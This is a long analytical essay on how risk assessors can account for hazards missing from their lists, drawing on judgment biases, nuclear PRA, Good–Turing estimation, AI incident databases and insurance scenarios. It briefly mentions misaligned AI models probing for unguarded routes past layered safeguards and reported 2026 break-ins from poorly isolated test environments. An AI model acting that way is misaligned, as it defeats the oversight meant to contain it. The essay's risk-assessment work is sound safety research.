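In Tel Aviv, 52 experienced physicians read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living one to ten years and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but the averages sum to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the figures in the medical literature. When medical students in Toronto judged only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%.

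The wording also affected decisions. Other students in Toronto read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

However, unpacking does not always raise the estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, and naming unusual ones lowered it. They argue that support theory can't explain this in its current form. The evidence that people neglect omitted causes is therefore stronger than the evidence that more detail always raises the estimate.

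### 272 experts and 24 risks

A long list can produce the opposite problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts rated 24 AI risks, which were the categories into which an earlier catalogue had sorted most, but not all, of 1,725 documented risks. The study's abstract and summary give no figure for "any other AI risk".

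The experts estimated the probability that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10% if existing practices continue, and all 24 more than 5% even with practical safeguards. Assuming that the other six are no less likely without those safeguards, the 24 probabilities under existing practices sum to more than 210%.

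That total can exceed 100% because the categories overlap and more than one catastrophe could happen. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". But the figures leave the overall probability of a catastrophe very uncertain. It must be at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone, and it would be at least 89% if the 24 risks were independent.

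The form of the question may have raised the individual figures. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an equal division would put 20% on each. The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks were 21.5% and 21.0%. These may well reflect what the experts believed, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. But a tendency to answer near 20% would inflate the estimate for any risk whose real probability is much lower. Researchers could test for this tendency by giving some experts a scale with more levels below "catastrophic".

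Adding "any other AI risk" as a twenty-fifth item would probably not have produced a good reserve for unlisted risks. Experts would have had little evidence for departing from an equal division among the items, so they could have given it too much probability. In the fault-tree experiment, participants gave "other" too little when they divided 100% between it and the named causes.

### Asking experts for a reserve

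The choice of formalism doesn't remove these biases. To get a value for either m(∅) or a catch-all, analysts have to ask experts a version of the "all other problems" question, and an expert who neglects what the list omits will probably underestimate it.

Belief functions let an expert express doubts other than doubt about whether the list is complete. In *Application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, most people who saw conflicting evidence about suspects kept supporting the suspects it implicated, but a minority withdrew some support because they were undecided. Analysts would need to ask about this indecision separately.

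The same error also affects the decision differently in the two formalisms. Suppose experts put the total probability of a catastrophe at 0.09 and, if unbiased, would assign 0.02 of it to unlisted hazards. A short list leads them to assign only 0.01 to unlisted hazards and the other 0.01 to the listed catastrophes. With a catch-all, the total is 0.09 either way and the board holds the model back. With the reserve on the empty set, the biased answers give a pignistic probability of 0.08/0.99, or about 0.081, and the board again holds the model back. Correcting the bias lowers this to the 0.071 of the original deployment decision, so the board releases the model, even though the experts' total probability of a catastrophe is still 0.09.

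This example holds the total fixed, but people who saw a shortened tree also judged failure less likely overall. An analyst could ask people for the total probability of a catastrophe before showing them the list, then ask how to divide it. This order seems sensible, though none of these studies tested it.

Naming more possibilities is the best-supported way to make people take omissions seriously, as the Stanford doctors' answers suggest. The examples should be plausible, given what Sloman and colleagues found about unusual ones. Redelmeier and colleagues also advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, but they say no simple method eliminates the effect. Clear boundaries between categories should also help, since ambiguity was part of the problem in the fault trees. However many hazards the analysts name, the list will still have an "other" entry that they can't unpack.

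Asking people to think of missing causes before they estimate can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people asked for more causes gave "other" a smaller share than people asked for fewer. They found the longer task harder and apparently concluded that other problems must be rare. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy the task felt, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they had recalled. Brainstorming first is therefore safer for specialists than for a general panel.

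*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* aims to reduce people's tendency to assign equal probabilities when they judge continuous quantities. It might help estimate the size of a loss, but it is less obviously useful for a list of named hazards.

People asked for a range instead of a single figure also tend to make it too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give bounds that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside them in 20 to 50% of cases. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none did. If a panel puts the catch-all's probability between 0.002 and 0.008, the board should not be very confident that it is below 0.01.

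A developer could measure the bias in its own experts by repeating the 1978 experiment with AI hazards. It would give half the experts the full list of known hazards and the other half a list with several removed, then compare the shares they give to "other". Suppose the experts, like the mechanics, give "other" about half of what it should receive, and they have put the catch-all in the running example at 0.005. The board releases the model at that figure, but doubling it to correct for the bias brings the probability of a catastrophe to 0.08, equal to the board's threshold. The same correction may not apply to hazards nobody knows about, but the board would at least learn how far its experts overlook known hazards when a list omits them.

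## How nuclear risk assessment handles accidents it did not list

Nuclear engineers have used fault trees for fifty years, and have argued for about as long over what the trees leave out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, encourages plant owners to estimate how often the accidents they can describe will happen. It does not ask for the probability of accidents nobody has thought of, and relies on physical barriers, safety margins and monitoring to protect against them.

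### From a power cut to a damaged core

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. NRC staff explain the method in answers to common questions. Analysts begin with initiating events, such as a leak or a loss of outside power. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They calculate the probabilities at the branches with fault trees, using the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. They then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in badly damaged fuel. The total is the core-damage frequency, the average number of such accidents per reactor per year.

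Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and a steam-driven pump with a 1 in 50 chance of failing before the power returns. If these failures are independent, the path damages the core

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00001

times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood knocks out the outside power, both generators and the pump. If the analysts left the flood off their list, they missed a contribution ten times as large as the one they calculated.

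Early assessments multiplied the failure probabilities of separate systems as if the failures were independent. In 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that three subsystems would all have to fail and that each failed once in a hundred years. Raju (2014) recounts this in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* and applies the same reasoning to the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami of 2011 disabled 12 at once. Modern assessments do better because they include an estimate for failures with a common cause. But that estimate comes largely from past failures, so it provides little information about causes too rare to have appeared yet.

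### A list that kept growing

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants. A serious fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the same year, but the study analyzed the fire's implications only cursorily. Analysts then developed detailed fire models and added them to later studies. They had also usually studied plants at full power, and a French study revealed this gap without any accident. It found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent at low power or during a shutdown as at full power.

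Critics attacked WASH-1400 soon after it appeared, and in 1977 the NRC commissioned a review by a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its 1978 report, the committee accepted that no set of trees can be mathematically complete, but it wanted analysts to show that they had omitted only small contributions. Raju reports that after the review, the NRC announced that it did not regard WASH-1400's estimates of overall risk as reliable.

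On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had warned that small leaks and human error mattered, so it had listed the accident in broad terms. But the study had examined two plants of other designs, and its methods dealt poorly with operators who misunderstand an accident and make it worse. As with Anthropic's pathways, whether an accident counts as unlisted depends on how broadly the list's categories are defined.

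Fukushima raises the same difficulty, since earthquakes and floods were familiar hazards. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) point out in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that assessments generally treated a plant as a single reactor in an ideal environment and left out the effects of one event striking a whole region and several reactors and fuel pools at once.

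### Predicted and observed accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents in that time: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. The table compares this record with the frequencies that manufacturers and operators calculated for three newer designs, and with the range that Sornette and colleagues give for light-water reactors, the most common type.

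| Source of the figure | Core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| VVER at Kudankulam, India, predicted | 1 in 10 million | 0.0015 |
| Westinghouse AP1000, predicted | 1 in 2 million | 0.008 |
| Areva EPR, predicted | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.011 |
| light-water reactors generally, predicted | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 to 1.5 |
| observed, Fukushima counted once | 1 in 2,541 | 6 |
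| observed, Fukushima counted three times | 1 in 1,906 | 8 |

Even when Fukushima counts as one accident, Raju calculates a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is as low as 1 in 10 million. The model assumes that every reactor has the same constant risk, but Raju finds that the conclusion holds even if safety improved greatly over time or differed greatly between regions. The record shows that reactors as a whole have been far less safe than these figures imply, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of a new design, because none of the eight accidents happened in one of the three newer designs.

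The older plants are a fairer test, and the evidence from them is less dramatic. Sornette and colleagues count 3 to 5 core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, where a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies about one. If accidents occur independently at that rate, the chance of three or more is between 8% and 19%, so that frequency could easily be right. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is at most 0.05%. The comparison also depends on Chernobyl, which was not a light-water reactor. Sornette and colleagues warn that such small numbers don't support broad conclusions.

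Recent estimates based on accident records range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, depending on which accidents and reactors are included. NRC staff object to this method altogether. Each estimate treats all the reactors in its group as identical, although the assessed risk of American plants alone varies by more than a factor of ten. Operators have also improved their plants in response to accidents, so the older record may overstate today's risk.

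If every plant is unique, no accident record can confirm the low figures either. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that in practice no direct observation can reveal a reactor's propensity for core damage. They also think the calculated figures are biased low, because the method cannot represent dependence between the events that threaten a reactor and the systems that protect it. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) recommend supplementing PRA with statistical experience, since PRA is weakest at estimating the overall level of risk.

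The estimated failure rates of individual parts have held up much better. NRC staff report that the rates used in PRAs generally agree with operating experience, and that early studies overestimated how often initiating events occur. So if PRAs understate the risk of core damage, the error is probably in how they model combinations of failures or in scenarios missing from the trees, and better data on pumps and valves would not fix either problem.

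### Known and unknown omissions

The NRC calls doubt about what a model leaves out "completeness uncertainty". Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) divide it into two kinds in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855).

| | Example | What the guidance relies on |
|---|---|---|
| known omission | a plant has no model of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown | extend the model, narrow the proposal, or show that the omission is too small to matter |
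| unknown omission | a way of failing that nobody has recognised | defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring of performance |

Plant owners can often deal with a known omission through a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome. For example, they might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nothing puts it out. If the resulting risk is still negligible, they don't need a detailed model of fires in that room. They can also drop an initiating event that happens less than once in a million reactor-years, provided that its frequency is also small compared with the plant's calculated core-damage frequency and that it could damage the core only if at least two safety systems failed independently. They can exclude some hazards without calculation, such as avalanches at a desert site.

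A bounding analysis covers only known possibilities. The guidance defines a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe, so the bound does not cover hazards they cannot imagine. Drouin and colleagues accept this limit and write that unknown ways of failing "cannot be addressed analytically", whatever kind of analysis engineers use.

Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that a plant can survive the failure of one. The layers include systems that prevent accidents, systems that control them, a containment structure around the reactor and plans for evacuating people nearby. A safety margin is strength beyond what the calculations call for. Monitoring should reveal trouble early enough for operators to correct it.

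### Barriers instead of a probability

Three Mile Island supports this approach. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. So little escaped that Sornette and colleagues leave the accident out of their count of large releases, though Raju includes it. The building's designers did not need to foresee the stuck valve or the operators' mistake. Adding a probability for "other accidents" to WASH-1400 would have required a guess and would not have reduced the release.

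Fukushima is evidence on the other side, since one wave overcame several layers of protection at once. Engineers use a list of floods to decide how high to build a sea wall, so a safety margin may protect only against larger versions of known dangers. Sornette and colleagues examined 99 incidents at nuclear facilities. The rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, but they found no significant change in the proportion that caused very large losses. They infer that the industry became much better at preventing incidents than at limiting their severity. This is only suggestive evidence that the later layers work less well than the early ones, because the incidents come from many kinds of facility and few were severe.

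Decision-makers also use the calculated frequency as if it covered every accident. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed safety arguments applies here. If an assessment gives a frequency of 1 in 2 million per reactor-year, a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 10,000 triples the expected frequency. Barriers may lower the real risk, but they do not correct the published number. Without some estimate of the risk from unlisted accidents, nobody can say how much safety margin is enough.

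NRC reviewers apply the least scrutiny when a risk estimate is about a tenth of the limit or lower, and more as it gets closer to the limit. The guidance uses the gap between the estimate and the limit only to decide how closely to check an application, but a regulator could also use it to leave room for unknown accidents. In the running example, a rule that listed catastrophes must stay below a tenth of the board's limit of 0.08 would allow them 0.008 and leave 0.072 for everything else. The analysts' 0.07 would be far too high to meet that rule.

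Such a rule places the reserve in the limit instead of in the beliefs. A regulator can fix it in advance for every developer, so that nobody can adjust the reserve to suit a release they already want. The factor of ten is still a judgment, and a developer would get no credit for searching thoroughly for hazards.

### Unknown causes as a branch of the tree

Spaceflight engineers have proposed doing what the NRC avoids. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018), the second of whom works at NASA, add an event called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree. This is a catch-all, and they estimate it by subtraction. Let K be the probability of failure from known causes and T the total probability from any cause. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

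U = (T − K) / (1 − K).

The value of K comes from the usual assessment, and T from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles have failed at least about once in 200 launches. If a PRA puts a new rocket's risk of failure from known causes at 1 in 1,000, and its designers expect it to do no better than earlier rockets, U is about 1 in 250, so four fifths of the risk comes from unlisted causes. This proportion is realistic, since an assessment early in the Space Shuttle programme identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent.

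Successful flights can lower this estimate, since they make a common unknown cause less likely. This is an advantage over holding the reserve on the empty set, where no evidence can reduce it under Smets's combination rule. Everett and Dezfuli also say that someone with no view of the total risk has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This seems too strong, because a reviewer who finds two missing hazards in a draft has good reason to suspect a third, even without a figure for T. Without that figure, though, the reviewer could not use subtraction to put a number on the suspicion.

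### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want developers to search for hazards systematically instead of choosing the ones that people mention most. Assessors start by going through the AI system's capabilities, the subjects it knows about and its affordances, meaning what its tools and access allow it to do. They use these to sample possible hazards and then trace how each could spread through society and cause harm. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

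This search would be more likely to find the financial collapse in the running example than a list that starts from three familiar catastrophes. The framework covers harm from interactions between AI systems and harm that spreads through economic institutions, so an assessor would at least have to consider the trading agents. The fault-tree experiment suggests that naming these categories matters, because people neglected causes that were not named in any branch.

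A systematic search can still miss hazards, particularly if it samples. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety. For "unknown unknowns" they recommend exploring how systems fail, repeating the assessment as conditions change, and allowing "ample buffer in risk assessed". This buffer is a reserve, and its size is still hard to choose. Their scale uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would be unjustified, so the buffer would have to be large to have any effect. In the running example, the figures of 0.07 without a reserve and 0.09 with one both fall in the band from 0.01 to 0.1, as does the board's limit of 0.08.

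*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), compares the nuclear industry with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees that certain unacceptable events will not happen. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI. They sketch a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. They concede that nobody can yet give strong guarantees about AI models, because their inner workings come from training, not from engineers' designs. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

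If AI developers borrow only the probabilistic half of nuclear risk assessment, they will have figures for their listed hazards but none of the protection that nuclear regulators rely on against unlisted ones. A guarantee does not automatically supply that protection. A proof that a model cannot help anyone make a particular virus covers only that hazard, while a proof that the model cannot send anything out of its computer would cover every hazard that requires it to do so, including ones nobody has described.

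### What a reactor has and an AI model lacks

Every core-damage accident includes a stage in which the fuel overheats. The amount of radioactive material is finite and engineers know where it is, so they can build one containment structure against many sequences of events, foreseen or not. AI catastrophes have no such common stage. A safeguard to prevent a model from explaining how to make a pathogen would not keep trading agents from setting off a financial panic.

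Reactors also consist of parts with known failure rates that engineers can test separately. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that modern AI systems do not divide up in this way and can discover new ways to fail. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Unlike a tsunami, a misaligned model or a human attacker may look for the one unguarded route. Safety layers that would fail independently in an accident could then fail together.

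More than 15,000 reactor-years were not enough to settle the dispute over core-damage frequencies. Frontier AI has a much shorter record, and Touzet and colleagues list the lack of historical data among the main reasons for uncertainty about it. The NRC's objection to treating different reactors as identical applies even more strongly to AI, since developers replace their best models within months. A year without a catastrophe is some evidence about the models in use that year but much weaker evidence about their more capable successors. Everett and Dezfuli's subtraction would also be hard to apply, because AI has nothing like the long history of rocket launches from which to estimate T.

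Some nuclear practices could still apply to AI. The limited release in the deployment example already works like a nuclear barrier. Developers can also test their barriers without a complete threat model, for example by checking that a supposedly isolated test environment has no internet connection. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI involved environments that failed this check.

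## Estimating unlisted hazards from incident counts and invented scenarios

AI developers have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often their lists miss one, but several organisations have collected thousands of reports of smaller AI incidents. Statisticians can use such records to estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes another method, in which one team invents detailed catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. Both methods could make a reserve less arbitrary, but each leaves out something the board in the running example would need.

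### Six kinds seen once

The statistical method comes from Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire explain in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Enigma's users picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order. People tended to pick sequences that someone had already used, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to be a repeat. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

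Suppose a developer has records of 200 incidents, sorted by kind, and six of the kinds have occurred only once. Take out any one incident and ask whether its kind still appears among the other 199. For exactly six of the 200, it does not. If the incidents happened independently and under constant conditions, any of them could equally well have come last. The chance that the last incident was of a new kind is therefore about 6/200, or 3%, and the chance for the next incident is nearly the same. In general,

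missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. The "missing mass" is the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen. It is an ordinary probability and has nothing to do with mass functions.

The algebra is short. A kind with probability p turns up exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

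Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

A kind with probability p is absent from n − 1 observations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the same sum, Σp(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, is also the average missing mass after n − 1 observations. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) traces the estimate's various properties to this identity. The identity holds for any probabilities, and we can use it without describing any of the unseen kinds.

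### How wrong the 3% could be

On average the estimate is very accurate. McAllester and Schapire prove that its bias is at most 1/n, which is half a percentage point for 200 incidents. But any one record can be much further off, and this one depends on just six incidents. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large n the mean squared error is approximately

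(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)],

averaged over possible records, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If four kinds in the developer's records have occurred twice, the typical error is about 1.9 percentage points.

| Measure of error | Result for the 200 incidents |
|---|---|
| bias | at most 0.5 percentage points |
| typical error, with four kinds seen twice | 1.9 percentage points |
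| typical error, for the least favourable distribution | 5.6 percentage points |
| 95% upper limit on the missing mass, McAllester and Schapire | 68% |
| 95% upper limit, using a later inequality | 36% |

The two upper limits are loose because they hold for every distribution of incidents. The lower of the two combines McAllester and Schapire's reasoning with a sharper inequality that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses to study false statements by chatbots.

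A small missing mass is especially hard to estimate, since an error of one or two percentage points may be larger than the quantity itself. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, however many observations there are. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass is 1.4 times as large under one as under the other. The Good–Turing estimate achieves a small relative error with enough observations if the distribution has enough rare kinds, as a power law does. Analysts who want that accuracy therefore have to assume something about the kinds they have not seen.

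### From a new kind of incident to a catastrophe

Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not be a reserve, because it covers incidents of any severity. If the missing mass is 3% and another 200 incidents occur next year, about six of them will be of kinds not on the present list. At least one such incident is practically certain, but none of them need be a catastrophe.

If one in 300 incidents of new kinds were catastrophic, the probability of an unlisted catastrophe that year would be about 0.02, which is the reserve in the running example. But the one-in-300 figure does not come from the counts. A record of 200 incidents without a catastrophe is compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 1.5% per incident, which would put the reserve at about 0.09. The chance has to be below 1 in 600 to keep the catch-all below the board's limit of 0.01, and showing that with the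 same confidence would take about 1,800 incidents without a catastrophe. Analysts would also have to assume that new kinds of incident are no more dangerous than familiar ones.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define a version that takes severity into account. They study how much of a machine learning system's working environment is poorly covered by its data, and they multiply the probability of each such situation by a weight for its consequences. Engineers can choose these weights for wearable sensors because they can list combinations of activity and sensor position in advance, but nobody can choose a weight for a hazard they have not thought of.

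Counting only catastrophes would avoid the problem of severity, but there are too few. The nuclear record has six core-damage accidents if Fukushima counts once. The estimated chance that the next will be of a new kind is 100% if each accident is classed as its own kind, and zero if all six are classed as "overheated fuel". For AI catastrophes, n is zero, so the formula is undefined.

### What counts as a kind

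The choice of categories matters just as much for ordinary incidents. Analysts who sort 200 incidents into "misuse" and "accident" will probably estimate the missing mass at zero, while analysts who treat every incident as unique will estimate it at 100%. Pal and colleagues saw the effect of finer categories in recordings of people's movements. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity into 44 states and then 78, the share of the data in thinly covered states rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples. That 95% is not an estimate of the missing mass, because they calculated it from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero.

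Fixing the categories before looking at the data would at least prevent analysts from adjusting them to get a particular estimate. This is hard for AI because there is no agreed set of categories. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews attempts to classify catastrophic AI risks and finds the choices "fairly subjective". A fixed scheme also needs a rule for recognising new kinds of incident. If every unfamiliar incident goes into an "other" category, that category soon contains several incidents, and the kinds seen only once are no longer counted as such.

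### AI incident databases

No published work appears to have applied the Good–Turing estimate to a database of AI incidents, but researchers have used it on the output of language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model knows beyond those it has produced. It uses a smoothed version of the estimate because the original varies so much between samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. They grouped the answers by meaning, estimated the missing mass and assigned it to a row labelled "Unseen". Threat models lack a catch-all like this, whose size is estimated from data. But the researchers could ask the same model the same question as often as they liked, whereas AI incidents can't be repeated on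 demand.

There are enough AI incidents to try the method. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a total of 1,460 for the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards for the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Several features of these records would distort the result:

- The unit of counting is uncertain. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gives the number of reports in the AI Incident Database, which is about four for each incident. If analysts counted reports, a kind of incident that had happened once but made the news four times would not count as seen once.
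- Journalists decide much of what gets in. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and contain too many involving large, English-speaking companies.
- Classifiers disagree. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that different people sort the same incidents and harms differently, and one misplaced incident can create or remove a kind seen once.
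- Harms that have not happened yet are missing. The AI Incident Database files these separately as "issues", including weaknesses that nobody has exploited so far.

MIT runs a tracker in which a language model classifies the database's reports and rates their severity across ten categories of harm. Using these classifications would make sorting more consistent. But with well over a thousand incidents and only ten categories, probably no category would contain exactly one incident, so the estimate would be zero.

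The incidents are not independent either. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 all involved the same misconfigured test environment. Suppose the 200 incidents in the invented record include these three, and no others of their kind. If the analysts count them as one event, the record has 198 incidents and seven kinds seen once, and the estimate rises from 3% to 3.5%.

Changing conditions are a more serious difficulty. McAllester and Ortiz describe the estimate as the probability that the next item from a "fixed distribution" will be new. But a new model's abilities can make possible a kind of incident that was impossible the year before, and the old counts include no evidence of it. An estimate of 3% might therefore be reasonable for next month's incidents involving current models but far too low for the first year of a much more capable one.

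### Insurers and invented catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues start instead with events that have not happened. They divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Events can move between groups only towards the observed one. "Dark speculation" is meant to move events from the third group to the second before they happen.

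Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an American programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers what they would have to pay if a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 a.m. on 19 September 2023. They sketch a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. An agency would write such a scenario, and underwriters would estimate how often an event like it might happen and how much it would cost. The agency would then combine these estimates with data on real losses, publish the result and write another scenario.

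People who invent a disaster may come to find it too plausible, so it matters that its probability is judged by separate underwriters, who can rate a frightening story as very unlikely. The Atlanta exercise was mainly about losses rather than probability, so it is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' task. Probability is the harder half for such a detailed story. A bomb at that corner at that minute has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to decide how wide a class of similar attacks the story represents.

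### Adding imagined losses to past ones

The loss model is a compound Poisson process, which is standard in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a random loss with an average of ξ, so the expected loss per year is λξ. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for slow, continuous changes in risk, but they deliberately leave these out of their procedure, so it would miss harm that builds up gradually.

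They compare two analysts. One adds the expected losses from observed and imagined events:

λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I.

This is called the "process-knowable risk estimate". The second analyst relies on past losses and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. Unless π is 1, the second analyst's estimate is lower than the first's by (1 − π)λ_I ξ_I.

Suppose past AI accidents have happened once every five years and cost 10 units each, while underwriters expect an imagined catastrophe to happen once a century and cost 300 units.

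| Events | Rate per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| observed | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| imagined | 0.01 | 300 | 3 |
| unimagined | unknown | unknown | left out |

The speculative analyst expects a loss of 5 units a year. An analyst who looks only at past losses expects 2, and one who notices half of the imagined risk expects 3.5. Relying only on past losses also understates how much the yearly total can vary. If the size of each loss is fixed, the standard deviation of that total is about 4.5 units without the imagined catastrophe and 30 with it.

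Carpenter and colleagues also show that speculation helps most in the early rounds, when the other analyst knows little and learns slowly. They further show that an agency should keep writing scenarios as long as the next one is worth more than the effort of writing and assessing it. That value includes both better estimates and any ideas for prevention. Under this rule, an agency could continue indefinitely if unimagined risks remain.

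These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The second analyst's "bias" is measured against the first analyst's estimate, not against the true risk. If the imagined catastrophe happens once in 500 years on average, the true expected loss is 2.6 units. The speculative estimate of 5 is too high by 2.4, and the estimate from past losses alone is too low by 0.6. Carpenter and colleagues consider overanxious underwriters, but their main treatment of error assumes that mistakes about losses average out to zero. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because detailed descriptions can raise everyone's estimates at once, as with the doctors whose probabilities for four exclusive outcomes summed to 164%.

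The paper also leaves unclear how to combine several scenarios about the same risk. Its formulas add them in one place and average them in another. Adding is right for two separate ways to attack a subway, but two estimates of the same attack should be averaged. If an agency added overlapping scenarios, it could make the risk look as large as it liked by commissioning more of them.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. A misaligned AI system might also choose harmful actions that people have not imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. They present no trial of the method and write that using it is the best way to find out whether it has value.

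### The events that stay unimagined

The process-knowable estimate contains no reserve for unimagined events. The paper's equation for total risk has a separate term for them, alongside the terms for imagined and observed events, but the estimate subtracts it. Carpenter and colleagues say that nobody can detect unimagined events, so these events don't affect the comparison between the two analysts. At the end of the paper, Carpenter and colleagues treat whatever remains unimagined as "exogenous", meaning that its size comes from outside the model.

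That is reasonable for comparing two methods of analysis, since both miss the same events. A board deciding on a release needs the total, which it would underestimate by stopping at the 5 units. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has speculated a lot may become overconfident about what is left. Each new scenario removes something from the unimagined group, but the analyst still can't tell how much remains, particularly if new technology keeps adding to it.

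### Whether probability needs outcomes that people can describe

Carpenter and colleagues give a more fundamental reason for leaving these events out. They cite a standard textbook by Patrick Billingsley to argue that a probability measure requires events that are disjoint and "articulable". They think this requirement isn't met if nobody can enumerate the possible outcomes or describe them precisely enough. They note in a footnote that some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, reject Billingsley's formulation.

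A catch-all meets the requirement. In probability theory, if "a listed catastrophe" is an event, then "no listed catastrophe" is an event too, even if no one can say what it contains. With "some other catastrophe" as a fifth outcome, the outcomes in the running example are disjoint and cover every case. Investigators could settle a bet on the fifth outcome by establishing that a catastrophe happened and that none of the listed causes was responsible. De Finetti's objection concerns infinitely many events, so it does not affect a list of five.

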